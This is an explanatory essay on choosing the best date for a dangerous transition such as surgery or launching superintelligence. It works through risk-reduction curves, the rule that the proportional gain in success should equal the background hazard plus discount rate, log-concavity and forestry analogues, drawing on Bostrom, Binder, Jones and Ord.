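# When to Make a Dangerous Transition: How the Risk-Reduction Curve Sets the Best Date

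## The choice of date and its terms

The problem of timing a dangerous transition is deciding when to take a step that may end in catastrophe. Preparation makes the step safer, but delay prolongs exposure to whatever the step would protect against and postpones its benefits. The problem arises in medicine, biotechnology, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and, in most of the recent literature, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI systems that far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. A good date depends on how fast the danger falls with preparation, and on whether that fall slows down, speeds up or stops.

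In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day, but a patient who survives it gains many years in better health. A more skilful surgeon might become available if the patient waits. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which other writers on AI had used, because a patient who declines surgery is still at risk from the disease, unlike someone who declines to play roulette.

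In an invented example with a slower disease than Bostrom's, the operation kills 20% of patients today, and surgeons expect that figure to fall to 15% in a year, 12% in two years and 10% in three. The disease kills 3% of waiting patients each year. A patient who has the operation now has an 80% chance of surviving. One who waits a year must survive the year (97%) and then the operation (85%), for a combined chance of about 82.5%. Waiting two years gives 82.8%, and waiting three gives 82.1%. Two years is the best of the four dates, even though the operation keeps getting safer after that.

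### The terms

The *transition risk*, r(t), is the probability that the transition ends in catastrophe if someone makes it at date t. Here it is the operation's death rate. The *risk-reduction curve* shows how r(t) changes as preparation continues and the date moves later. For this patient, it runs 20%, 15%, 12%, 10%. The *success probability*, s(t), is 1 minus r(t), which gives 80%, 85%, 88%, 90%. Calculations mostly use s because the overall chance of survival is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the transition.

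The *background hazard*, h, is the yearly rate at which other dangers end the prospect while one waits. At a constant h of 0.03, the chance that the prospect survives t years is e^(−0.03t), which is 97% after one year, 86% after five and 74% after ten. The *discount rate*, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a later benefit counts for less. A patient with a ρ of 0.02 values a recovery next year about 2% less than a recovery today, apart from the chance of dying in between. The sum of the two rates is the *cost of waiting*, D = h + ρ, here 0.05 a year. At that rate, the best of the patient's four dates is one year away instead of two. Adding the rates assumes that the benefit begins with the transition and is far larger than anything the waiting years hold. If those years have substantial value of their own, D alone doesn't determine the best date.

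The *proportional gain in success*, s′(t)/s(t), is the yearly rate of increase in the success probability, s′(t), divided by its current level, s(t). A rise from 85% to 88% in a year is a gain of three points, or 3.5% proportionally, and a rise from 88% to 90% is a proportional gain of 2.3%. For a patient who loses 3% a year by waiting, the first gain is worth a year's wait but the second is not. The general rule for the best date comes from this comparison.

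An *interior optimum* is a best date later than now and earlier than never, such as the two-year date. A *corner solution* is a best choice at an end of the range, either now or never. If the disease killed 10% of waiting patients a year, the chance of surviving both the wait and the operation would fall from 80% today to 76.5% after a year and 71% after two, so the patient should have surgery now. "Never" can be the best choice for a patient who would live ten more years untreated and forty if cured, when the operation kills nine patients in ten and has no prospect of improvement. Surgery gives that patient four years on average, compared with ten if the disease is left alone. A *local optimum* is a date better than those just before and after it, though perhaps not the best of all. The *floor*, f, is the level below which further preparation cannot bring the transition risk, since a few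 patients will die under any surgeon.

### The danger of staying and the danger of leaving

Writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in what humanity could achieve) have names for the patient's two dangers. A *state risk* comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as living with heart disease, and a *step risk* comes from moving from one condition to another, such as by having the operation. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and notes some earlier mentions. The philosopher Toby Ord calls a step risk a *transition risk* in *The Precipice* (2020).

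A state risk accumulates for as long as the state lasts, which is a standing reason to leave the state soon. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk begins only when the transition begins, and its size generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. Taken alone, a step risk therefore gives no general reason to hurry or to wait. The choice depends on whether preparation would reduce the particular danger.

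Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about *The Precipice*, described state risks as dangers to address as fast as possible and transition risks as dangers to manage as sustainably as possible. This is sensible advice when either kind of risk occurs alone, but not when making the transition would also end the state risk. Hurrying then shortens exposure to the state risk but raises the transition risk. Certain biological capabilities might permanently lower the risk from pathogens but raise it briefly during their development. Some geoengineering projects could permanently reduce the risks of climate change, but a botched deployment might itself be a catastrophe. Superintelligence poses the same tradeoff if a safe system could defend people against other threats.

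State risks and step risks also mix in practice. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argued that ordinary state risks such as asteroids and nuclear war add very little danger per year, and that the stronger reason against delaying superintelligence is the arrival of other new technologies in the meantime, including synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Each of those is a step risk. But for a planner who can neither prevent them nor predict when they will arrive, they act like an addition to the background hazard, because a longer wait makes it more likely that one of them comes first.

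### Four shapes of curve

Two risk-reduction curves can start at the same risk but have very different best dates. In the invented figures below, every curve starts at 40%, and each row shows the transition risk in a given year of preparation.

| Shape | Now | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 40% | 27% | 20% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| Exponential fall to a floor of 10% | 40% | 25% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
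| S-shape | 40% | 38% | 30% | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Sudden step | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Under diminishing returns, each year of work removes less risk than the year before, but the work never stops helping. Surgeons who learn mainly by practice would produce roughly this pattern. In an exponential fall to a floor, the risk above the floor shrinks by a constant proportion, here half every two years, and the floor remains. The top two rows are nearly the same for a decade, but if both patterns continue, the risk in year 20 is under 7% on the diminishing-returns row and still 10% on the row with the floor. Someone with only a few years of evidence could hardly tell which curve the risk was following.

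An S-shaped curve is almost flat at first, for example while a field spends years building instruments it can't yet use, then steep, then flat again. A step curve stays flat until some event, such as the approval of a new device or the proof of a key result, and then drops at once.

The shape of real curves is a matter of judgement. According to McAleese, progress in research on making superintelligence safe slows over time because researchers solve the easy problems first. But it also speeds up as more researchers join and as existing systems come to resemble the eventual one, which makes experiments more relevant. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel, so that risk falls in a straight line from 50% in 2022 by about one percentage point a year, but describes these estimates as very uncertain.

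A curve of success probabilities is *log-concave* if its logarithm bends downward everywhere, which means that its proportional growth never rises. In the row with the floor, the success probability grows by 25% over the first two years, then by about 10%, then by about 5%, and the curve is log-concave. In the S-shaped row, the successive gains are roughly 3%, 13%, 26%, 9% and 2%, which rise before they fall, so that curve is not log-concave.

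In the step row, with a background hazard of 3% a year and no discounting, the chance of success is 60% for a transition made now, 56% for one made in year 2 and 53% for one made in year 4. A planner who looked only four years ahead would go now. But the chance rises to 79% in year 6, so going now is only a local optimum.

### How the timing models developed

On Bostrom's (2003) most conservative estimate in *Astronomical Waste*, each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause or prevent would last only years or decades. He concluded that, for a utilitarian who counts all possible future lives, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years (one per cent of a billion years is 10 million).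 His argument is about whether to put effort into faster or safer progress. It doesn't include a risk-reduction curve, so it doesn't give a best date. Bostrom added that someone concerned with existing people would have to give speed more weight.

Bostrom (2026) attributes to Damon Binder (2021) a model in which the decision-maker chooses only when to deploy a superintelligent system. The aim is to maximise the chance that humanity both survives until then and comes through the deployment. The only inputs are the background hazard and the success curve. The best date is when the proportional gain in the chance of success has fallen to the level of the background hazard. This simplicity depends on assuming that success is worth so much that nothing before it counts, and that all successes are equally good.

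The economist Charles Jones applied growth theory to the question in a working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, and then in a journal article, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. In the working paper's simplest model, a planner chooses how long to run a technology that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is 1% and well-being rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles, the planner runs the technology for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction reaches about one in three. At 2% a year, the planner never starts. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as people get richer, the 40 years can shrink to 4.5 and the cumulative risk to 4%. Jones describes the two yearly risks as made up for illustration, so how much the duration changes with the assumptions matters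 more than any single duration.

In that model the danger comes from using the technology, and preparation does not reduce it. The planner chooses how long to run the technology and, in a richer version with a one-time risk, whether to adopt it at all, but not when to start. Jones acknowledges in the conclusion that it may be optimal to delay the technology until the risk can be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added that option. Houlden's planner chooses the length of both a pause and the run that follows, and the yearly risk of running the technology falls exponentially during the pause. The original results included many cases with no pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a note that a coding error had produced local rather than global optima, and that corrected code shows non-zero pauses to be best in some of the settings.

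Bostrom's 2026 paper returns to the date of a single launch, but the aim is now to maximise the expected life-years of people already alive, in later versions adjusted for quality and discounted. Because the years before launch also count, never launching can be best when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it. In other cases, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. It is short when safety improves very fast, because the risk is soon low, and also when safety improves very slowly, because waiting does little to reduce the risk.

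In one of Bostrom's extensions, the decision-maker chooses both how long to take to reach the capability and how long to pause before deploying it. In another, tests give noisy evidence about how dangerous the system is, and the decision-maker chooses a policy instead of a date, launching soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it fails.

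## The rule for the best date

The heart patient had four dates to choose from and could calculate the chance of survival for each. A planner who can make the transition at any moment can find the best date directly, using a formula and a little calculus.

Suppose that only a good outcome counts, and give an immediate, certain success the value 1. A planner who intends to go at date t must first survive until then, which has probability e^(−ht). The benefit also arrives t years late, which reduces its worth by a factor of e^(−ρt). The transition then succeeds with probability s(t). The product of the three is the value of going at date t:

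V(t) = e^(−Dt) s(t), where D = h + ρ

Taking natural logarithms (ln) turns the product into a sum, ln V(t) = ln s(t) − Dt. The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so the date with the highest ln V also has the highest V. The slope of ln V is s′(t)/s(t) − D. At an interior optimum the slope is zero, which gives the condition for the best date:

s′(t)/s(t) = h + ρ

Because s = 1 − r, the same condition in terms of the transition risk is −r′(t)/(1 − r(t)) = h + ρ.

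The left side is the proportional gain in success from a little more preparation, and the right side is the proportional loss from a little more waiting. A short wait is worthwhile while the gain is larger. For the heart patient, the gain, measured as a continuous rate, was 6.1% in the first year, 3.5% in the second and 2.2% in the third. The best wait was therefore two years when the loss from waiting was 3% a year, and one year when it was 5%.

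The value of success does not appear in the condition for the best date. If success is worth a trillion lives instead of a billion, V is a thousand times larger at every date, so the best date stays the same. This holds only if the waiting years have no value of their own.

Binder's model is the version without discounting, s′(t)/s(t) = h. Both h and ρ can vary over time. If the hazard varies, the planner compares the gain at each date with the hazard at that date. Binder also assumes that an attempt to build a superintelligent system always produces one. Dropping this assumption changes little as long as a failed attempt is cheap and harmless. If only one attempt in three works, trying now brings a third of the expected gain or loss that it would if success were certain, and the sign stays the same.

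### Growth in success, not decline in risk

The rule compares the yearly loss from waiting with the proportional gain in the probability of success. The most common misreading is to use the percentage fall in the remaining risk instead of that gain. Suppose the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth in a year, to 9%. The probability of success rises from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of about 1.1%. If the loss from waiting is 2.5% a year, the planner should go now, even though the risk is falling by 10% a year.

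The mistake can cause large losses. If the risk keeps falling by a tenth every year, a planner who compares that 10% with the 2.5% annual loss from waiting will never go. After 20 years the risk is down to 1.2%, but the value of going has dropped from 0.90 to 0.60.

The two rates have a simple relation. Let k = −r′(t)/r(t) be the proportional rate at which the risk is falling. Then

s′(t)/s(t) = k × r(t)/(1 − r(t))

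The fraction r/(1 − r) is the odds of catastrophe, which are 1 to 9 at a risk of 10% and even at 50%. The same one-tenth fall in risk is therefore worth very different amounts at different levels:

| Risk before | Risk after | Success before | Success after | Proportional gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 10% | 19% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 20% | 18% | 80% | 82% | 2.5% |
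| 10% | 9% | 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 99% | 99.1% | 0.1% |

The two rates are equal at a risk of 50%. The fall in risk overstates the benefit of waiting below that level and understates it above. The relation also gives an easily applied form of the rule, which is to make the transition when the odds of catastrophe have fallen to D/k.

Another shortcut is to compare the yearly loss from waiting with the number of percentage points by which the risk falls in a year. This is nearly right when success is already likely, but not when the risk is high. If the risk is 90% and falls by one point a year, the success probability s rises from 10% to 11%. That is a proportional gain of 10%, so waiting is better even if it loses 2.5% a year. Binder notes that the shortcut can only understate the benefit of waiting, because s is never more than 1 and the proportional gain is therefore never smaller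 than the gain in points. A planner whose yearly gain in points exceeds the loss from waiting should always wait a little longer. If the gain in points is below the loss, the planner still has to divide it by s before comparing the two.

### Risk that falls exponentially towards zero

The rule has an exact solution when the risk falls at a constant proportional rate k with no floor, so that r(t) = r(0)e^(−kt). The odds of catastrophe must fall to D/k, which happens when the risk reaches

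r* = D/(k + D)

The planner goes at once if the risk is already at or below r*. Otherwise the wait is the time the risk takes to get there:

t* = (1/k) ln(r(0)/r*)

The starting risk affects the length of the wait but not the risk at which it ends.

In Binder's example, the risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, with no discounting. The threshold is 0.001/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 1%. A planner would wait about 39 years to reach it from a starting risk of 50%, and about 23 years from 10%.

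A yearly percentage fall differs from the continuous rate k. Bostrom converts one to the other with k = −ln(1 − g), where g is the fraction by which the risk falls in a year. For a fall of 10% a year, k is 0.105, so the difference hardly matters and Binder's threshold remains close to 1%. For a fall of 50% a year, k is 0.69, and for 90% it is 2.3. Someone who uses g instead of k in the formulas for a fast-falling risk will therefore accept too much risk.

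When D, the loss from waiting, is much smaller than k, the threshold r* is close to D/k, so doubling D nearly doubles the acceptable risk. For people now alive, Bostrom uses a hazard of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. With the same 10% yearly fall in risk, that hazard raises the threshold from 1% to 19%, and adding a 3% discount rate raises it to 34%. These figures are upper limits in Bostrom's model, which also counts the years before launch. In that model, an immediate launch is not optimal if the risk exceeds (h + ρ)/(h + ρ + k), however good life after the transition might be.

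The best date depends on k in a less obvious way. The table shows the result for an initial risk of 50% and a loss from waiting of 2.5% a year. Making the transition now has a value of 0.50.

| Rate of fall in risk, k | Go when risk reaches | Best wait | Value at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 45% | 3.2 years | 0.50 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.1 years | 0.54 |
| 10% | 20% | 9.2 years | 0.64 |
| 20% | 11% | 7.5 years | 0.74 |
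| 50% | 4.8% | 4.7 years | 0.85 |
| 100% | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 0.90 |

If k is 2.5% or less, the planner goes immediately. Faster progress always lowers the risk at which the planner should go, but it also shortens the time needed to reach any given level of risk. Once progress is fast enough, the second effect outweighs the first, so the wait is longest at intermediate rates, as in Bostrom's calculations.

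Binder argues from the threshold formula that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk. A government that fears a war will care about its own survival as well as humanity's, so its hazard is higher and it will accept a larger gamble. If it puts its hazard at 1% a year, its threshold is about 9%, while humanity's stays at 1%. The technique might bring the danger below the government's threshold while leaving it well above humanity's.

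Suppose the risk is 12% and a new technique would halve it. With the technique, the government launches now at 6%. Without it, the government waits almost three years, until ordinary progress has cut the risk to 9%, and then launches anyway. Here the technique makes the launch safer. The argument that it does harm therefore also requires that something would otherwise have kept the government from launching at 9%, such as an international agreement or a more patient developer who got there first.

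### Peaks, troughs and log-concave curves

The first-order condition, s′(t)/s(t) = D, holds wherever V is momentarily flat. That can be the top of a peak or the bottom of a trough, so the planner also needs a second-order test. The slope of the proportional gain is s″(t)/s(t) − (s′(t)/s(t))². At a date that satisfies the first-order condition, s′/s equals D, so the date is a local optimum if

s″(t)/s(t) < D²

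and a local minimum if the inequality runs the other way. Put simply, the proportional gain must be falling as it passes the cost of waiting. At a D of 2.5%, D² is only 0.000625, so a success curve that bends upward by more than a trace fails the test. The exponential solution always passes, because its success curve bends downward everywhere.

On the S-shaped curve tabulated earlier, the first date that satisfies the first-order condition is close to the worst choice in the first eight years. With a hazard of 3% a year and no discounting, the condition is met when the proportional gain rises through 3% a year. The gain averages 1.6% a year over the first two years and 6.1% a year over the next two, so this happens within the first four years. But the chance of overall success is 60% for a transition made now, 58% in year 2, 62% in year 4 and 76% in year 8.

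A log-concave success curve removes this problem. If s(t) is log-concave and D is positive, there is at most one interior optimum, and the best date is now if the proportional gain is already at or below D at the start. The proof takes four steps:

1. If s is log-concave, the proportional gain s′/s never rises.
2. The slope of ln V is s′/s − D, so that slope never rises either. Once it turns negative, it stays negative.
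3. V therefore climbs to a single peak and then falls for good. If the slope is zero or negative at the start, V never climbs, and no later date is better than now.
4. The gain cannot stay above D forever, because s would then grow at least as fast as e^(Dt) and would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. If there is a climb, it ends at a finite date.

If the success probability grows at exactly the rate D for a while, every date in that stretch is equally good, so the optimum is a range of dates instead of a single date.

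On a log-concave curve, a planner can decide whether to go this year by comparing this year's proportional gain from waiting with this year's loss from waiting. This reduces the amount of forecasting needed. On any other curve, a gain smaller than the loss shows only that a short wait isn't worthwhile, and a much longer one still might be.

The converse also holds for smooth curves. If the proportional gain rises anywhere, then at any cost of waiting between its lower and higher values, V falls, rises and eventually falls again. This leaves two competing dates, one of which may be now. A smooth curve therefore has a single candidate date at every cost of waiting if and only if it is log-concave.

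*Log-concave probability and its applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2005) applies the same mathematics to an example in economics, in which used-car owners decide whether to pay for an appraisal that would prove their car's quality. If a certain function of quality always rises, there is one cutoff quality, and the owners of all better cars pay. Otherwise, some appraisal costs produce several possible cutoffs. The planner's loss from waiting corresponds to the appraisal cost.

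### The reversed hazard rate

We can apply these theorems to timing problems by restating the problems in terms of probability. Suppose one fatal flaw remains in the technology, and researchers will fix it at some unknown date. The success probability s(t) is then the chance that they have fixed it by date t. Statisticians call such a function a *cumulative distribution function*, F(t), and its slope is the *probability density*, f(t).

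The proportional gain s′/s becomes f/F, which is the *reversed hazard rate*. This is the chance per year that researchers fixed the flaw just at date t, given that they have fixed it by then. The ordinary *hazard rate*, f/(1 − F), is the chance per year that they will fix it next, given that they haven't yet. It equals −r′/r, the proportional fall in the remaining risk. So the person who compares that fall with the loss from waiting has used the hazard rate when they should have used the reversed hazard rate.

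*When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026), a paper that compares two measures of statistical spread, proves that the reversed hazard rate never rises if and only if F is log-concave. Bagnoli and Bergstrom give several ways to recognise a log-concave function without calculating the rate.

The easiest test is to check that the density f never rises, since f/F must then shrink as F grows. A success curve is therefore log-concave whenever each year of preparation removes no more percentage points of risk than the year before. Curves with diminishing returns pass this test, and so do straight lines. On McAleese's straight line from 50%, for example, the success probability grows by 2% in the first year and by less each year after that. On those figures, a planner in 2022 should have gone ahead at once if the loss from waiting was 2% a year or more, and should have waited about 17 years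 if it was 1.5%.

An S-shaped success curve can still be log-concave. If the density rises and then falls, F is S-shaped, and it is log-concave whenever the density is, as with the normal and logistic distributions. On a logistic curve, the proportional gain falls from the beginning, even while the yearly gain in points is growing. The invented S-shaped curve is not log-concave because its chance of success is already 60% while progress is almost nil, so the proportional gain starts near zero and has to rise.

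Research may not accumulate at a constant rate over time. Bagnoli and Bergstrom show that a log-concave function stays log-concave when its input is a concave, increasing function of another variable. So if success is log-concave in the total amount of research done, it is also log-concave in time when researchers work at a steady or slowing pace. If the field is growing quickly, total research is convex in time, and the result no longer guarantees that success is log-concave in time.

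If a transition succeeds only when several independent things go right, s is the product of their probabilities, and their proportional growth rates add up. If the chance that the technical safeguards work is growing by 2% a year and the chance that the institutions in charge behave well is growing by 1.5%, the planner should compare 3.5% with the yearly loss from waiting. A product of log-concave curves is log-concave, because its logarithm is a sum of curves that all bend downward. An average of log-concave curves may not be, so a planner who is unsure which of two curves is right may have more than one candidate for the best date, even if each curve alone has a single best date.

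Readers using the catalogue of distributions in Bagnoli and Bergstrom should also see Zou (2025), *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, which summarises their review and makes several corrections.

### The longest delay that can pay

Even a planner who knows nothing about the future shape of the curve can put a limit on the best delay. A later date t is at least as good as now only if

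e^(−Dt) s(t) ≥ s(0)

Preparation can at most raise s(t) to 1. The inequality therefore requires e^(−Dt) to be at least 1 − r(0), which gives

t ≤ ln(1/(1 − r(0)))/D

If the initial risk is 20% and waiting loses 2.5% of the value a year, the longest wait that could be worthwhile is 0.223/0.025, or 8.9 years. After that, the planner has lost more by waiting than even a completely safe transition could recover. Binder's analysis uses the same idea to bound the optimal date when the hazard may vary but never drops below some minimum.

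| Initial risk | D = 0.1% a year | D = 1% | D = 2.5% | D = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 years | 5.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 10% | 105 years | 10.5 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 20% | 223 years | 22 years | 8.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 693 years | 69 years | 28 years | 14 years |
| 90% | 2,303 years | 230 years | 92 years | 46 years |

The bound holds for every curve, log-concave or not. It depends on the initial risk, the yearly loss from waiting and the assumption that only a good outcome counts. In the left-hand column it is too loose to settle any practical argument, but towards the right it can rule out a proposed delay without any debate about the pace of safety work. The bound also gives the minimum initial risk needed to justify a delay. For example, a 15-year delay with a loss of 2.5% a year makes sense only if the initial risk is above 31%.

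No smaller limit would work for a planner who knows nothing about the curve. Suppose waiting loses 2.5% a year, and the risk stays at 20% for 8.9 years and then drops to zero. Going on that day is as good as going now. Smoother progress leads to much shorter waits. If the risk instead falls exponentially from 20%, the best wait is at most about 3.2 years, however fast the risk falls.

If the risk can't fall below a floor f, the best achievable success probability is 1 − f, and the limit becomes ln((1 − f)/(1 − r(0)))/D. A floor of 10% cuts the limit in the 20% case from 8.9 years to 4.7. The planner can also recalculate the limit as time passes. With no floor, if the risk has fallen to 8% after three years, waiting more than another 3.3 years can't help.

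If D stays above some positive minimum, waiting forever has a value of zero, because the background hazard or the discount rate eventually wipes out the whole prize. Any transition with some chance of success is better, so in this model a planner should always make the transition eventually, however dangerous it is. Never making the transition can be best only when life without it has value of its own, as it did for the patient who could live ten more years untreated.

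### The same rule in forestry

Foresters faced this problem long before anyone applied it to technology. A growing tree gains value each year, but the owner could fell it, sell the timber and earn interest on the money. If the timber is worth p(t) at age t and the interest rate is i, the present value of felling at age t is e^(−it)p(t), which has the same form as V(t) with timber in place of success. The best age to fell the tree is when the proportional rate at which the timber's value is growing has fallen to the interest rate, so that p′(t)/p(t) = i.

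If a tree's value rises with the square of its age t, its proportional growth rate is 2/t, so at an interest rate of 3% the owner should fell it at about 67 years. The rule is harder to misread here, because an owner naturally thinks of growth relative to the tree's current value.

In 1849, Martin Faustmann added the value of the land to the calculation. Cutting down the trees frees the land for another crop, so each year of delay also postpones every later harvest, and the owner should cut somewhat earlier than the single-tree rule implies. A one-time transition has no later harvests to postpone, so the single-tree rule fits it better.

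For a forester, the background hazard is fire. *The effects of the risk of fire on the optimal rotation* (Reed, 1984) shows that when fires strike at random at a constant average rate and destroy the whole stand, they change the best felling age just as adding the yearly rate of fire to the discount rate would. With a 1% yearly chance of fire, the owner of the tree in the example should fell it when its growth has dropped to 4%, at 50 years instead of 67. The two rates add, as they do in h + ρ, because the chance that the tree has not burned and the discount factor on later income both shrink exponentially.

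In *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing*, Reed and Apaloo (2010) examined thinning, in which a forester removes some trees so that the rest grow better. They found that the fire rate can be added to the discount rate when thinning doesn't affect the chance of fire. But thinning may make fire more likely for a time, and they treated that case separately. A dangerous transition also needs separate treatment if preparing for it adds to the background hazard, for example when researchers build hazardous prototypes to study them.

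Price (2011), in *When and to what extent do risk premia work?*, considered threats that change with the age of the trees and disasters that leave some timber fit for sale. The rule still works when the threat changes, because the owner compares growth with the hazard at the trees' current age. When a disaster destroys part of the timber's value, only the lost share counts. If a fire leaves half the value and the owner sells the timber immediately, a 1% yearly chance of fire adds half a percentage point to the interest rate.

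## Setting the cost of waiting

The planner must choose the rates h and ρ before the condition s′(t)/s(t) = h + ρ can give a date. Planners who agree on every fact can still choose values of h that differ by a factor of more than 25, because h is the yearly chance of losing whatever they hope to secure through the transition, and they may hope to secure different things.

### Humanity's survival or people's lives

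A planner who cares only about humanity's long-term future should set h to the yearly chance that something other than the transition destroys that future. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of the main dangers over the next hundred years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
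| Other dangers of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

Ord also put unaligned AI at 1 in 10. If the transition is the launch of superintelligence, that danger belongs in r(t), and adding it to h as well would count it twice. If the other dangers are independent, they come to about 9% over the century, or 0.09% a year, which is close to the 0.1% in Binder's example. Nearly all of the 9% comes from the top three rows, one of which covers dangers that nobody has yet foreseen. Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

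A planner who cares about the people now alive should base the cost of waiting on the rate at which they die. Bostrom subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 years, rounds the result to 40 remaining years, and so uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year.

The choice of values also changes the meaning of r(t). Bostrom notes that, for existing people, the transition risk can stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills. If a disaster killed 90% of people and the rest rebuilt, a planner counting existing lives would treat that as a 90% loss, while a planner counting only the long-term future might treat it as a small one. Someone who switches from one value of h to the other may therefore need a different risk-reduction curve too.

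Bostrom includes only *pure time preference* (caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later) in the discount rate ρ, because h already covers the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. He uses rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% a year. A planner who counts all future lives equally has almost no reason to discount. By the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, a year's delay loses about a billionth of what the galaxies could support, so this planner's ρ is about one in a billion per year.

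The next table applies the exponential solution from the previous section to a transition risk that starts at 50% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. Success has a value of 1 and failure 0, so making the transition now has an expected value of 0.50 in every row.

| What the planner counts | D per year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Value at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, with other dangers far below Ord's estimates | 0.01% | 62 years | 0.1% | 0.99 |
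| Humanity's survival, with other dangers near Ord's estimates | 0.1% | 39 years | 1% | 0.95 |
| The lives of existing people | 2.5% | 9.2 years | 20% | 0.64 |
| The lives of existing people, discounted at 3% | 5.5% | 3.4 years | 35% | 0.53 |

When D is much smaller than k, each tenfold reduction in D adds about ln(10)/k, or 23 years here, to the wait. An error of a factor of three in Ord's estimates would change the 39-year wait by about 11 years, while choosing between survival and existing lives as the basis for D changes it by 30 years.

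Setting D too high or too low can greatly reduce the value of the transition. If the right figure is 0.1% and the planner uses 2.5%, the transition comes after 9 years and has a value of 0.79 instead of 0.95. If the right figure is 2.5% and the planner uses 0.1%, the transition comes after 39 years and has a value of 0.37 instead of 0.64, so the planner would have done better to go at once.

The 2.5% figure also gives too many early deaths, even though it gives the right average remaining life, because real death rates are low for most people and climb steeply with age. By Bostrom's count, 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. In his model, a successful launch gives everyone still alive the same long life, so the benefit depends on how many people survive until then.

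At a constant death rate of 0.75% a year, the best delay in the table's example would be almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would be 7%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay with realistic death rates is between 9 and 20 years, still well short of 39.

### Counting the years before the transition

So far a good outcome has been the only thing of value. But people who wait are also living their lives. Suppose that life before the transition is worth q₀ a year, and that success is worth W at the moment it happens. The value of going at date t is then

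V(t) = q₀(1 − e^(−Dt))/D + e^(−Dt) s(t)W

The first term is the value of the years spent waiting, reduced for the chance of dying during them and for discounting. At any date, a little more waiting adds q₀ of ordinary life and s′(t)W of extra expected success, and it loses D s(t)W of the prize. These balance when

s′(t)/s(t) = D − q₀/(W s(t))

The new term, the value of one year of ordinary life as a share of the expected prize, lowers the effective cost of waiting, and it matters most when the prize is modest. With a success probability of 80% and a prize of 1,400 years of life no better than today's, it takes less than 0.1 points off a D of 2.5%. With a prize of only 60 years, it takes off about 2.1 points, leaving 0.4%.

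Bostrom's formula for the acceptable risk is a special case. When the risk falls exponentially, s′(t) equals k r(t). Putting that into the condition and solving for the risk gives

r* = (D − q₀/W)/(k + D)

The appendix to Bostrom has the same result in different notation. In that model, successful superintelligence cuts the death rate to m₁ = 1/1,400 a year, about the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and life afterwards has a quality of q₁ a year. The prize W is therefore q₁/(m₁ + ρ). If there is no discounting, life after the transition is no better than today's, and the risk falls by 10% a year, then r* is 18.6%. If the years spent waiting had no value, r* would be 19.2%.

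Many people would also refuse gambles that are acceptable under this formula. Few would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Bostrom models this reluctance by letting each extra year of life add less value than the one before, with a curvature taken from health economics. For an initial risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate and a later life twice as good, the best delay rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 25% to 21%.

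### When never is best

A planner who never makes the transition receives q₀/D, the value of ordinary life until it ends. Subtracting this from V(t) shows how much any given date gains over never:

V(t) − q₀/D = e^(−Dt) W (s(t) − b), where b = q₀/(DW)

The number b is the *break-even success probability*. Making the transition at date t is better than never making it if the success probability s(t) is above b, and worse if s(t) is below b. Never making it is therefore best only if preparation can never raise s(t) above b. If the risk falls towards a floor f, this happens when f is at least 1 − b. The heart patient, who would live ten years untreated and forty if cured, has a b of 10/40, or 25%. An operation that kills seven patients in ten is therefore worth having, but one that will always kill nine in ten is not.

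The same formula gives the best-known number in Bostrom's paper. With 40 years of life on one side and 1,400 on the other, b is 2.9%, so launching superintelligence at once beats never launching it at any risk below 97%. The number depends heavily on the size of the prize:

| Life expectancy after success | Quality of later life relative to now | Highest risk at which "now" beats "never" |
|---|---|---|
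| 1,400 years | Same | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 98.6% |
| 60 years | Same | 33.3% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 66.7% |
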